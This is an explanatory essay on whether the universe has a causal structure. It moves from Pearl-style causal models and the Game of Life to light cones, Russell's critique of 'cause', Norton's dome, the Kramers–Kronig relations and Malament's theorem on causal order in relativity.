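# Causal structure in physics as an assumption for agents

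## What does it mean to say that the universe has a causal structure?

A universe has a causal structure if its events are ordered so that a few earlier, nearby events determine each one, or at least its probability. A window broke because a stone hit it, and the stone flew because someone threw it, while the weather on another continent affected neither event. People reason this way all the time, and most theories of how a rational agent should learn and choose assume a world in which such reasoning works. Whether the actual world is like that depends both on physics and on what exactly the claim means.

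The exact vocabulary comes from statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces it to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and identifies two later books as particularly influential, one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and one by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. These researchers wanted to infer causes from data about people, crops and diseases. Applying their vocabulary to a whole universe brings difficulties that a field trial does not have.

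### A causal model of a lawn

A causal model consists of a set of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule giving each variable's probabilities from its direct causes. The direct causes of a variable, which have arrows pointing straight into it, are its parents. Take three variables, each true or false on a given morning: rain, a running sprinkler, wet grass. Rain and the sprinkler both have arrows into the grass. Rain also has an arrow into the sprinkler, because the owner tends to leave it off in bad weather. Some invented numbers complete the model:

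- Rain falls on 30% of mornings.
- The sprinkler runs on 10% of rainy mornings and on 50% of dry ones.
- The grass is always wet if there is both rain and sprinkling, wet 90% of the time if there is only one of them, and never wet if there is neither.

The graph is acyclic: no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. One can therefore take the variables in order, rain first and grass last, and multiply:

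P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler | rain) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

The vertical bar means "given". The chance of a dry morning with the sprinkler running and the grass wet is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 31.5%. In any acyclic model, the probability of a complete set of values is likewise the product of each variable's probability given its parents.

Every pair of variables in this small model has an arrow between them, so the formula excludes nothing; any table of probabilities for three variables can be written as such a product. Restrictions come from missing arrows. If we add a fourth variable, whether the lawn is slippery, with wet grass as its only parent, then once someone knows that the grass is wet, learning about the rain doesn't change the probability that the lawn is slippery. This is an instance of the Markov condition, under which a variable is independent, given its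 parents, of everything except its descendants. The restriction becomes severe with many variables. An arbitrary table for ten true-or-false variables requires 1,023 numbers, while a model in which no variable has more than three parents requires at most 80.

Now suppose that the owner's neighbour looks over the fence and sees the sprinkler running. That is evidence about the weather, and the chance of rain drops from 30% to about 8%. Suppose instead that the neighbour climbs over and turns the sprinkler on, whatever the weather. The chance of rain stays at 30%, since nobody dries the sky by opening a tap. The neighbour has made an intervention: setting a variable from outside, which cuts the arrows into it and leaves all other rules unchanged. In the product, the factor P(sprinkler | rain) drops out, and the sprinkler simply has the value that the neighbour gave it:

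P(rain, wet | do(sprinkler on)) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler on)

The "do" is Pearl's notation, and it marks the difference from ordinary conditioning. For the lawn, the two come apart as follows.

| What the neighbour does | Chance of rain | Chance of wet grass |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the sprinkler on | 8% | 91% |
| Turns the sprinkler on | 30% | 93% |
| Sees the sprinkler off | 44% | 39% |
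| Turns the sprinkler off | 30% | 27% |

Someone who only watched would estimate that the sprinkler raises the chance of wet grass by 52 percentage points. The true effect is 66 points. The estimate is too low because mornings without the sprinkler are rainier than average, and the rain hides part of the sprinkler's effect. Watching can also suggest an effect where there is none. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives the example of ice cream sales and crime, which are correlated even though cutting the sales would hardly reduce crime. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a third activity, imagining, from seeing and doing. Imagining covers questions about what would have happened if things had gone otherwise.

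A product formula alone does not make a model causal. The lawn's table of probabilities also factors in the opposite order, starting from the grass:

P(wet) × P(sprinkler | wet) × P(rain | wet, sprinkler)

This gives exactly the same chances for everything the neighbour might see. But if we read it as a causal model, with arrows from the grass to the sprinkler and from both to the rain, it implies that turning the sprinkler on would lower the chance of rain to 5% and turning it off would raise it to 62%. The essay *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* makes this point with similar records of rain, sprinkler and pavement. Whoever draws the arrows is therefore making a claim about the world beyond the probabilities.

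### Four claims about a universe

In a causal model of a universe, the variables are the conditions at particular places and times. The statement "the universe is causal" combines four claims, each of which could be false while others are true.

1. Order: no event is among its own causes, so the arrows form no cycles.
2. Locality: each event depends directly only on its immediate surroundings in space and time.
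3. Direction: of two events joined by an arrow, one is the cause and the other the effect.
4. Separate changeability: one part of the world could be different while the rules for all the other parts stayed put.

A toy world makes them easier to tell apart. The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together at each tick under one fixed rule. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A living cell with two or three living neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next tick. As a causal model, Life gives each cell nine parents: the cell itself and its eight neighbours, all at the previous tick. The rule guarantees order, because parents always belong to the previous tick, and locality, because every parent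 is either the cell itself or an adjacent cell.

Small changes to the rule can break one property and preserve another. If every cell counted the living cells across a whole finite grid instead of among its eight neighbors, the rule would no longer be local, because each cell would have the entire grid as its parents, but the order from tick to tick would remain. If a single cell took its state from the following tick, the graph would contain a loop.

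A less obvious problem is that a world's history may not determine which way its causal arrows point. In Life, an empty grid and a grid with one living cell both lead to an empty grid, so nobody can work out the earlier state from the later one. In reversible automata, by contrast, each state has exactly one predecessor, which a second local rule recovers. Someone who had only the complete record of such a world could draw all the arrows forwards or all of them backwards, and either drawing would be acyclic and local.

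Probabilities often leave the same choice open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if X and Z are correlated but become independent once Y is known, then X may cause Y and Y cause Z, Z may cause Y and Y cause X, or Y may cause both. An exception is when two independent causes share an effect. In *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, gives the example of a burglar alarm that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off. The two events are independent, but once the alarm is known to have rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. If there are no hidden common causes, only one arrangement of causal arrows produces that pattern. What gives the arrows their direction in the actual world is a separate question.

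To intervene on something, one must be able to change it separately. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the main statistical frameworks, associates structural models of the kind used here with mechanisms that stay the same under intervention. For example, the grass must respond to water in the same way whoever opened the tap. In Life, a programmer can stop the run, flip a cell and restart it, and the same rule still applies, but the programmer is outside the grid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* considers a model that includes everything, in which the state of the entire universe at one time is said to cause its state at a later time. Pearl holds that in such a model "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside the model to intervene. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger objects that one can imagine the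 universe's state set to some other value and use the laws to calculate what follows.

Reutlinger needs only a change on paper for an intervention, while Pearl seems to require some process that could bring the change about. Even well inside the universe, that requirement can be hard to meet. The moon's gravity causes the tides, yet any process that shifted the moon by moving another massive body might also disturb the tides directly. The philosopher James Woodward answers that Newton's theory still gives a definite result for a change in the moon's pull alone, and that this is enough to support the causal claim. But if changes on paper are enough, then causation tends to appear wherever a law connects two quantities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. In a reversible world, one could set the later state on paper and calculate the earlier one, so the later state would count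 as a cause of the earlier one, and causation would lack the direction that ordinary causal claims give it.

### The light cone

Locality limits how fast influence can spread. In Life, the effects of a change spread by at most one cell per tick. If two copies of a grid differ in a single cell, then after ten ticks they can differ only within a square of 21 by 21 cells around it. If the grids for successive ticks are stacked in order, the region of possible influence widens into a pyramid.

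Physics has its own version of causal structure, based on the speed of light. According to special relativity, no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. The light cone of an event is the set of events that it could reach, or be reached from, by a signal no faster than light. Two events a distance d and a time t apart lie in each other's light cones if d is no greater than c × t, where c is the speed of light. Sunlight takes a little over eight minutes to reach Earth, so a flare on the Sun at noon cannot affect anything on Earth at five past twelve.

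The flare and the events on Earth at five past twelve lie outside each other's light cones, and observers moving at different speeds may disagree about which came first. Neither can influence the other, so this disagreement creates no contradiction about cause and effect. All observers agree on the order of two events that lie inside each other's cones. The cones therefore give a causal order, a partial ordering that determines which events can influence which and leaves many pairs unordered. Each cone has two halves, one on each side of the event in time, and because they have the same shape, the shape doesn't determine which half contains the causes.

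In *Causal Universes* (2012), Yudkowsky derives the light cone from causal diagrams. He imagines someone who knows statisticians' causal diagrams but no physics, and who wants a version of them for a continuous world. In a diagram, a variable's parents screen it off from the rest of the graph. A continuum has no adjacent nodes, so a small region replaces the parents: the conditions a short time before an event, within a short distance of it, screen it off from everything except its own consequences. Both the time and the distance can shrink towards zero. The simplest way to relate them is a constant that converts one into the other, and in the actual universe that constant is c. Yudkowsky notes that Newton did not expect such a rule. Yudkowsky already knew the answer, so the derivation shows that causal models fit relativity well but doesn't explain why the world should be this way. He also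 grants that the picture fails on interpretations of quantum theory in which measurement collapses the wave function.

### Causation, determinism and prediction

None of the four claims requires causes to be mechanical. If a wizard waves a wand and a rock therefore rises, waving the wand caused the rock to rise. In *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen*, Yudkowsky considers a psychic who names cards before seeing them, supposedly by no causal process. He argues that if the guesses really match the cards, then the card influences the guess, the guess influences the card, or some third thing influences both, and that an ordinary causal diagram can represent each case.

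A causal world also doesn't have to be deterministic. In a deterministic world, the state at one time, together with the laws, fixes every later state. The lawn is not deterministic, because the sprinkler alone leaves the grass dry one time in ten. Life could be made random too. If each cell independently followed the rule with 99% probability and did the opposite otherwise, it would still have the same nine parents. Determinism also doesn't guarantee causal structure. The variant of Life in which each cell's next state depends on a count over the whole grid is deterministic but has no locality.

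Determinism and causal structure are nevertheless linked. One can rewrite a probabilistic model as a deterministic one by giving each variable an extra input that stands for everything the model omits. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that if these extra inputs are independent, the Markov condition holds, and with it the product formula. Pearl takes large-scale systems to be deterministic, so that the probabilities reflect only the omitted causes. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that the condition can fail where chance is genuine. A cause might have two effects that a single chance event produces together or not at all, and then knowing the cause would not make the effects independent. Daniel Hausman and Woodward have defended the condition for chancy systems too. A causal world can contain chance, but the product formula needs some assumption about how the chances are distributed,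 and determinism with independent omitted causes is the easiest one to supply.

A world can be deterministic and still be hard to predict, because prediction depends on what someone inside or outside it can work out. Conway's Game of Life is deterministic, yet one famous five-cell pattern takes 1,103 ticks to settle down, and no general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether another given pattern will ever arise from it. Something can also predict an event without causing it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle up by hand doesn't change the weather.

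### Does the claim exclude anything?

In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky was looking for a rule that separates meaningful statements from meaningless ones, and proposed that a universe is a connected fabric of causes and effects. This idea would be empty if it fitted every possible experience, so he asked readers whether the claim that "everything is made of causes and effects" constrains experience at all, and whether anyone could describe what a world without such a structure would look like.

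One reader answered that it constrains nothing, because for any series of observations one can posit a single hidden cause, such as God's will, with an arrow to each. The lawn example partly supports this, since any table of probabilities factors if the diagram has enough arrows. Requiring an acyclic order therefore puts almost no constraint on the probabilities that an observer sees. Another reader pointed out that in the equations that usually govern change over time, conditions at a point depend on a small neighbourhood a moment before. A world could instead obey only elliptic equations, in which a change at one place on the boundary alters the solution everywhere at once. Everything in that world would depend on everything else, and no diagram with few arrows would describe any of it. The reader was unsure whether such a world could contain observers.

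Yudkowsky argues in *Causal Universes* that saying the universe has a causal structure excludes most of the worlds that logic allows. The world of the Harry Potter novels is excluded because of one device, an hourglass that carries its wearer back into a past that never changes. Such a history can be consistent, but its events have no order in which one could compute them one after another. Logic can describe any set of histories that satisfy some set of relations, and he writes that this range looks vastly larger than the set of universes with "locally determined, acyclically ordered events".

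Counting the possible laws in his own toy case, a four-by-four grid of cells that lasts three ticks, gives an idea of how much larger. One complete history takes 48 bits to write down, so there are 2^48 conceivable histories, about 281 trillion. A law in the widest sense is any division of these histories into allowed and forbidden. There are 2^(2^48) such divisions, a number with some 85 trillion digits. The laws built like Life's, with one rule by which nine cells at one tick fix a cell at the next, number at most 2^512, which has 155 digits. A bigger grid would increase only the first of these two totals. The comparison shows how specific the claim of causal structure is when it includes locality as well as order. But it leaves out laws that involve chance, and it doesn't show how probable a causal world is, because there is no reason given to treat all conceivable laws as equally likely.

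Some readers objected instead that causal diagrams are a tool for people with limited knowledge. A being who knew every fact would have no use for them, they said, so it is odd to say that the world itself consists of causes and effects. Another reader replied that such a being could still notice that all the particle paths together solve a local equation. The four claims partly support both sides. Order and locality are patterns that could be found in a complete record of the world. Separate changeability concerns what would happen if something were different, which matters most to someone who does not yet know what will happen and has a choice to make.

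The assumption that the world is causal could therefore be false without contradiction. Yudkowsky is tempted to go further and suppose that only causal universes can be real, though he admits he does not know why this one is causal. He also gives a reason for caution, which is that someone certain that reality must be a finite diagram with separate nodes would have had no hypothesis that matched continuous space. Anyone who gives non-causal worlds a probability of exactly zero can never raise it, whatever the evidence.

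## Do the fundamental laws of physics mention causes?

The basic laws of physics are equations that relate quantities to one another, and no term in them stands for a cause. Bertrand Russell argued from this against the law of causality in *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem*, a lecture he gave to the Aristotelian Society in November 1912. He pointed out that the word "cause" never occurs in gravitational astronomy, and called the law "a relic of a bygone age" that survives only because people wrongly suppose it does no harm. A hundred years later, Huw Price still found the lecture influential and controversial in *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*.

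### Russell's argument

Russell criticized the principle "same cause, same effect", according to which some second event always follows a given event after a fixed interval. His example, in the version he reprinted in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*, is a penny in a ticket machine. Some time must pass before the ticket comes out, and an earthquake may wreck the machine in that time. To guarantee the ticket, the cause must also include the absence of an earthquake, and then of any other interference nearby. Each addition makes the cause rarer. Once it includes the whole environment, it will almost certainly never happen again, so a law about what always follows it would have no further cases to cover.

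So the principle is unreliable if it describes causes loosely and useless if it describes them exactly. Russell argued that science moves steadily towards exactness. "Bodies fall" is a rough regularity, but how fast they fall depends on the air, the latitude, the altitude and, in theory, the position of the Moon. The differential equation stays the same from case to case, and it gives an answer even for circumstances that have never occurred before.

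This objection is weaker against causal models than against the principle Russell had in mind. The rule for a variable in a causal model is also a function, which gives the variable's value for every combination of its parents' values, whether or not that combination occurs more than once. In Conway's Game of Life, exact causes recur constantly, because a cell and its eight neighbours have only 512 possible states.

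Russell's point about time is harder to answer. In Newton's theory of gravity, the positions and velocities of the planets at one instant are enough to calculate their positions at any other. The same formula works for a future eclipse and for one the Babylonians saw. Russell concluded that, under such laws, later states fix earlier ones just as earlier states fix later ones. One might reply that a cause has only one possible effect, while an effect, such as a man's death, could have had many causes. Russell answered that this impression comes from describing the death vaguely and its cause precisely. If we describe the cause only as "he drank arsenic" and the effect as the exact state of the whole world five minutes later, then the cause could have had many effects.

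Russell spoke of including the whole environment, or the whole universe, in the calculation of an event. Relativity reduces this requirement, but it remains large. An event one second from now depends on the complete present state of everything within 300,000 kilometres, more than three quarters of the way to the Moon. That ball is a slice through the event's past light cone. For an event a minute away, the radius is 18 million kilometres. Nothing inside the ball can be left out, since a burst of radiation from its edge could arrive in time to affect the event. The laws can therefore be local without giving any event a short list of causes one second earlier. Linford (2025), in *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere*, credits this version of the argument to the philosophers Blanchard and Latham.

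Nobody could collect the data in time, either. In *On Causality and Predictivity* (2026), the physicist Damiano Anselmi notes that an observer knows at most what lies in their own past light cone, and the past light cone of any later event is larger. Light from the edge of the ball arrives only when the event itself happens, so something unseen could always be on its way.

Russell argued that prediction is possible because some systems behave in nearly the same way whatever the rest of the universe is doing. The Earth is such a system for falling stones, but not for tides. If gravity grew stronger with distance, so that the remotest stars mattered most, the world could be just as lawful and no one would ever find out. On this view, to say that one event causes another is to describe the simplest kind of nearly isolated system. Russell regarded the existence of such systems as "a piece of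 good fortune". He later became more willing to accept causal terms in science, according to PhilPapers' *causal eliminativism*. Many philosophers of physics now hold a milder position, neo-Russellianism, which accepts that causes are real but denies that they are part of fundamental physics.

### A mass that starts to move by itself

Russell held that the equations of physics make it possible in theory to calculate the arrangement of bodies at any other time from their state at one time, though he left open whether such laws also cover human choices. The philosopher of science John D. Norton argues that even Newton's equations sometimes do not determine what happens next. In *Causation as Folk Science*, Norton (2003) poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks cause and effect govern nature: either requiring a science to be causal restricts what that science may claim about the world, or it doesn't.

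If the demand that science be causal restricts what a science can say, the record is discouraging. Seventeenth-century thinkers dropped purposes from the list of fundamental causes. Newton considered it absurd that one body should act on another across empty space, yet by the nineteenth century physicists had grudgingly accepted that gravity did so. Causation then came to mean only determinism, which quantum theory also overturned. On the standard account, even the most complete description of a radium-221 atom gives only a 50% chance that the atom will decay within 30 seconds. If the demand restricts nothing, any science can be called causal, and Norton compares doing so to a hymn of praise to an imaginary idol.

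His best-known example comes from Newtonian mechanics, where most people would expect causation to be safe. Norton, in *The Dome*, imagines a small mass at rest on top of a frictionless dome. If r is the distance from the top, along the surface, and g is the strength of gravity, the surface at r lies below the top by

h = (2/3g) × r^(3/2)

Gravity pulls a unit mass down the slope with a force equal to g times the steepness of the surface, which here comes to √r. At the top, where r = 0, there is no force. Newton's second law then requires the acceleration to equal the force:

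d²r/dt² = √r

One solution is r = 0 at all times, and the mass never moves. But there is another for every choice of a time T:

r = 0 up to time T, and r = (t − T)⁴/144 afterwards

Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is also the square root of (t − T)⁴/144, so the equation holds. According to this solution, the mass sits still until time T, which could be a day or a million years away, and then slides off in some direction, although nothing has pushed it or changed around it.

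Norton argues that this does not break Newton's first law, under which a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it, although it appears to. He checks the law at each instant. Up to and including T, the mass is at the top, where both the force and the acceleration are zero. At every later instant it is already off the top, and the force there accounts for its acceleration. There is no first instant of motion at which to look for a cause, because T is the last instant of rest, and between T and any later instant there are others. Some critics think the first law requires more than this instant-by-instant version does.

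The result seems less strange when the motion is reversed in time. If someone slides the mass up the dome at exactly the right speed, it comes to a halt at the top and may stay there. Newton's laws allow any such motion to happen in reverse, so they also allow the mass to rest at the top and then slide off. On a hemispherical dome, though, a mass with exactly the right speed would take forever to reach the top, so the reversed motion has no beginning. On Norton's dome, the force changes so abruptly near the top that the climb takes a finite time and the usual mathematical guarantee of a single solution doesn't apply.

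The absence of probabilities matters more than the absence of determinism, because a causal model can include chance but needs a rule that gives each variable's probabilities. Symmetry suggests making every direction of the slide equally likely, but no similar assumption works for the time it starts. If every one-second interval from now to eternity had the same probability, that probability would have to be zero, and the mass would never move. One could assume a constant rate of departure, as with radioactive atoms, but neither the dome nor Newton's laws determine that rate.

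No real object can have this shape, because the dome's curvature grows without limit towards the top and a surface made of atoms can't do that. In a later article, *The Dome* (2008), Norton rejects the complaint that the example is "unphysical" and relies on illegitimate idealisation. He doesn't need a real dome for his main point, which is that Newton's laws do not contain a principle that every event has a cause. Someone who believes in the principle must get it from elsewhere. But an imaginary dome is no evidence that anything has actually happened without a cause.

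Norton is content for people to keep talking about causes. He compares them to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists believed heat to be. Heat is not a fluid, but it behaves exactly as if it were one when it passes along a metal bar without turning into work. He says causes are as real as caloric, because physics implies that, in suitable conditions, the world will behave as though it contained them.

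### Effective strategies

If every event depends on everything in a large ball of space, it is hard to say why some actions are worth taking. The philosopher Hartry Field illustrated the problem with a fire that one person sprays with a hose while another prays for it to go out. Both actions are in the past light cone of the fire's going out, and the laws relate that event to everything in a slice of that cone, including the movements in the praying person's brain. Nothing in the laws identifies the hose as the cause and the prayer as irrelevant, but someone whose house is burning needs that distinction to decide what to do.

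Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that the difference between effective and ineffective strategies is objective. She began with a letter from an insurance company for college teachers, which told her that its policyholders lived longer, on average, than people who bought from commercial insurers. This was true, but buying a policy would not have lengthened her life. Having a policy was evidence of a long life because the company sold its policies to teachers, who tended to live longer anyway.

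Cartwright argued that better statistics can solve this only if one first knows which groups to compare. The policy's apparent benefit should vanish when teachers who have it are compared with teachers who don't. To show why the choice of groups matters, she used graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were admitted at a lower rate than men overall, but not in general within individual departments, because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Dividing the figures by department is right because the choice of department affects the chance of admission. Dividing them by some irrelevant trait could also make a correlation appear or disappear. The correct groups hold fixed the other causes of the outcome, so one must already know some causes to infer others from the statistics.

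This is a strong argument against Russell's advice to drop the word "cause" altogether, but a much weaker argument that causes belong to fundamental physics. A Russellian could take the complete state of the world, change only the purchase of the policy, and use the equations to calculate correctly how long the buyer lives. But the equations would also allow a different past to be calculated from the same altered state. People keep the past fixed and let the future vary, though the equations don't require this. Field thought reconciling Russell with Cartwright was probably the central problem in the metaphysics of causation. Many attempts look for the direction missing from the equations in the special state in which the universe began, while *Is There Causation in Fundamental Physics?* (Adlam, 2022) distinguishes a causal order that needs no direction.

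Mathias Frisch, another philosopher of physics, thinks that Russell and Norton have concentrated on the equations and ignored how physicists reason with them. Astronomers never have complete data for a slice of a light cone. They record a few points of light at a few places and conclude that there is a star, because a common source best explains why the signals match. In Frisch's view this reasoning is causal, and physicists need it because the equations yield almost nothing from such scattered data. Norton could accept this as a description of useful practice. To go further, Frisch needs a case in which a causal assumption adds to the content of a physical theory.

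### Light in a piece of glass

The case that he chose concerns how materials respond to light. When an electric field acts on glass, it pulls the charges in it slightly apart. Call the field E and the resulting displacement P. If the response is proportional to the field, P at any time is a sum of contributions from the field at other times:

P(t) = ∫ χ(s) E(t − s) ds

Here χ(s) is the response at a time s after a brief kick. The causal assumption is that χ(s) = 0 whenever s is negative, which means the glass doesn't respond to a field before the field arrives.

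Physicists usually measure the response to steady waves, one frequency at a time. For a wave of frequency ω it is

χ(ω) = ∫ χ(s) e^(iωs) ds, with s running from 0 to infinity

This integral is a complex number. Its real part describes the displacement in step with the field, which determines how strongly the glass bends light, and its imaginary part describes how much light the glass absorbs. If ω is also complex, equal to a + ib with b greater than zero, the contribution at each delay s is multiplied by e^(−bs), which shrinks as s grows. The integral therefore converges even better than before, and it gives a function that is analytic, meaning it has a derivative at every point, in the upper half of the complex plane. If χ(s) extended indefinitely to negative s, the same factor would grow without limit there, and the argument would fail.

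The rest is a standard theorem. The integral of an analytic function around a closed loop is zero. Take χ(ω′)/(ω′ − ω), and a loop that follows the real axis, steps over the point ω in a tiny half-circle and returns along a huge arc above. If χ dies away at high frequencies, the arc contributes nothing, while the half-circle contributes −iπχ(ω). What remains along the axis must balance it, and separating the real and imaginary parts gives the Kramers–Kronig relations:

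Re χ(ω) = (1/π) ∫ Im χ(ω′)/(ω′ − ω) dω′

Im χ(ω) = −(1/π) ∫ Re χ(ω′)/(ω′ − ω) dω′

(Both integrals run over all real frequencies and approach ω′ = ω evenly from both sides.) Anyone who has measured how much light a material absorbs at every frequency can calculate how it bends light.

The assumption that light cannot leave a material before it enters limits how the material can absorb light. A flash that begins at noon is a sum of endless waves that cancel exactly before noon. If glass could remove one of those waves and leave the others untouched, the rest would no longer cancel, and light would come out of the glass before the flash went in. A material that absorbs some frequencies must therefore shift the waves at other frequencies.

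A charge on a spring with friction, a common model of an electron in glass, shows the relations at work. Let ω₀ be its natural frequency and γ the strength of the friction. With the charge and the mass set to one, the equation of motion and the response are

d²x/dt² + γ dx/dt + ω₀² x = E(t)

χ(ω) = 1/(ω₀² − ω² − iγω)

The response becomes infinite at two values of ω, ±√(ω₀² − γ²/4) − iγ/2. If γ is positive, both lie in the lower half of the plane, so the upper half is clear, as required. The first relation also holds at zero frequency. The absorption is γω/((ω₀² − ω²)² + γ²ω²), and dividing it by ω, integrating over all frequencies and dividing by π gives 1/ω₀², which is how far a constant field of strength one stretches the spring.

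Frisch argued that the causality requirement adds empirical content here that electrodynamics lacks. Norton (2009), in *Is There an Independent Principle of Causality in Physics?*, replied that the theory of these effects needs no such principle. He argued that physicists already presume the response is zero before the field acts, and that calling this a "causality condition" merely adds a label. In his view, any broader principle of causality used to justify the condition either fails or becomes too vague to use.

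The spring's equation alone doesn't require the charge to stay still until the kick. It also allows a history in which the charge has been swinging all along and the kick stops it. Because of the friction, the swings in that history grow without limit the further back one goes, so one can exclude it by assuming that the swings were always bounded. Together with positive friction, that assumption gives the Kramers–Kronig relations with no mention of causes, which favours Norton. Without friction, though, both histories are equally well behaved, and the physicist has to choose one. Friction also has its own direction in time, which needs an explanation.

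Norton's "label" does at least stand for something that experiments can test. Fearn and Gibb (2003), in *Dispersion Relations and Relativistic Causality*, use Edward Titchmarsh's theorem that, for suitable functions, a response is zero at negative times if and only if it obeys the dispersion relations. They add the relativistic requirement that no signal travels faster than light does in a vacuum, and conclude that a material's refractive index must approach 1, its value in empty space, at very high frequencies. The two sides could agree on every measurement of this kind.

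There is still a reason to call the condition causal. If a technician always turned on the field just after the glass had become polarised for some other reason, the record would show the displacement coming before the field. But χ(s) would still be zero for negative s, because χ describes how the glass responds to an independently applied field. The condition is therefore about interventions, and a record of when things happened wouldn't contain it. Frisch seems right that physicists use causal information here. That doesn't settle whether the information is fundamental, since the technician is outside the glass.

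### With nothing outside

Pearl held that causality disappears from a model of the whole universe because no one outside the universe can intervene on it. Anselmi takes the more extreme view that there are no causes in nature, because causes make sense only as things external to physics and nothing external to nature can act on it.

Anselmi's example is an equation that the physicist Paul Dirac used for a charge that loses energy by radiating. In this equation, the acceleration at one moment depends on the force during a short time τ afterwards. If someone outside the system pushes the charge at noon, it starts to move slightly before noon. Its response has an infinity at ω = i/τ, in the upper half of the complex frequency plane, which violates the assumption behind the Kramers–Kronig relations. If the force instead comes from a spring that is part of the system, the equation has the same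 form and still refers to later times, but its solution is an ordinary damped oscillation. The initial position and velocity completely determine this motion, so the future no longer appears to influence it. Anselmi concludes that causality and its violation only have meaning relative to something outside the system.

This fits well with Pearl, but it is doubtful that a cause outside the system must also be outside physics. A laboratory generator obeys the laws of physics, and it can still be external to a piece of glass as long as its setting doesn't depend on what the glass is doing. It follows only that causes are relative to a boundary between a system and what lies outside it, and that the universe has no such boundary. Anselmi also has a use for the stronger conclusion, because he defends a theory of quantum gravity in which the usual causal order breaks down over times shorter than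 about 10⁻³⁷ seconds, and he wants to show that little is lost as a result.

Reutlinger's alternative was to make imaginary changes to the state of the universe. In electromagnetism, however, the field on any sphere around a charge has to match the charge inside it at the same instant, however large the sphere is. One therefore can't add a charge here, even in imagination, without changing the field far away. General relativity contains similar constraints. Linford quotes the philosopher Carl Hoefer on the consequence, which is that altering things here and now requires simultaneous alterations in places that light from here could not yet have reached, and nobody would call those alterations effects. Even imaginary changes therefore can't be made as separately as causal models require.

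According to an old argument, the world would be chaotic if fundamental physics had no causes. Thomas Hobbes, Jonathan Edwards and, in the twentieth century, Arthur Prior each held that if things could begin without a cause, nothing would explain why only some things begin, in some places and at some times. Linford defends the neo-Russellians against this objection, without trying to prove them right, by arguing that laws can limit what happens even if they are not causes. For example, electric charge is conserved, so a region that starts with no net charge cannot acquire any unless some enters. Similarly, no two electrons can be in the same state, which stops certain dying stars from collapsing completely and leaves white dwarfs.

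Linford's most striking example is a flaw in Newton's theory. Newtonian mechanics has no upper limit on speed, and five or more particles that attract one another can fly off to infinity in a finite time. If this process is reversed in time, objects arrive from infinity with no earlier trace. Philosophers of physics call these objects space invaders. In the actual universe, light cones rule them out. A reviewer objected that light cones are already a causal notion, since they specify what can cause what. Linford answers that they specify only what can depend on what, in either direction, and that a rule against some influences doesn't show that the permitted ones are causal.

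The protection is incomplete. Linford notes that general relativity allows objects to emerge at random from the ring-shaped singularity inside a rotating black hole and, like Newton's laws on the dome, gives no probabilities for what will come out. He assumes that such singularities are always hidden behind a horizon, which physicists have conjectured but not proved.

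## Where do the order and the direction of causation come from?

The light cones of relativity give events an order but no direction, so the two need separate explanations. The order comes from the geometry of spacetime, and physicists know a good deal about it. The direction seems to depend on how the universe began, on what kind of being is asking, or on both.

### From one time to a partial order

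In Newton's physics, a single universal time both orders events and measures how long they last. In *Time and causality in quantum gravity*, Anastopoulos (2026) separates these two roles and treats order as more basic, because we can know that one event came before another without assigning a number to the interval between them. In relativity, only the partial order of the light cones remains. In this order, if A precedes B and B precedes C, then A precedes C, and no event precedes itself.

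This partial order fixes the geometry of special relativity. *Spacetime from causality* (Wüthrich and Huggett, 2020) traces this discovery to Alfred Robb's work from 1911 onwards. Someone who knew only which events can influence which others could work out all the distances and durations, apart from the choice of unit. General relativity makes this harder, because matter bends spacetime and the light cones tilt and widen from place to place.

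In 1977 the philosopher of physics David Malament proved how much survives. Take two spacetimes, each with a consistent choice of which half of every light cone is the future, and write p ≪ q if something slower than light could travel from p to q. Suppose that both spacetimes are distinguishing, which means that no two events have the same future and no two have the same past. If the events of the two spacetimes can be paired off so that the relation ≪ always agrees, then the pairing is smooth and the geometries satisfy

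g′ = Ω² × g

Here g and g′ are the metrics, the tables of numbers used to calculate lengths and durations near each event, and Ω is a positive factor that may vary from event to event. The causal order therefore fixes the geometry except for its local scale.

Causal order can determine the metric only up to a scale factor at each event. In four dimensions, the metric has ten independent numbers at each event. Light travels in the directions to which the metric assigns zero length, and multiplying all ten numbers by the same factor leaves those directions unchanged. The light cones therefore determine only the nine ratios between the numbers, which is why *Quantum Fields on Causal Sets* (2010) says that causal structure determines "9/10ths" of the metric. Before Malament, Stephen Hawking and two colleagues had proved that the order determines these ratios for spacetimes known to have the same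 topology, meaning that their parts connect in the same way. Malament showed that the order alone determines the topology too.

The conditions matter because causal order can't distinguish between events on a closed timelike curve, a path that always runs forward locally yet returns to its own past. Every event on the curve can reach every other, so they all share the same past and future. *Classical General Relativity*, a survey by Malament, considers the extreme case, in which every event in the spacetime can reach every other. Any shuffling of the events then preserves the order, so the order contains no useful information. In 1972 the philosopher John Earman used such spacetimes to argue that causal order could not be the basis of everything general relativity allows, and Wüthrich and Huggett agree that he was right about the full theory.

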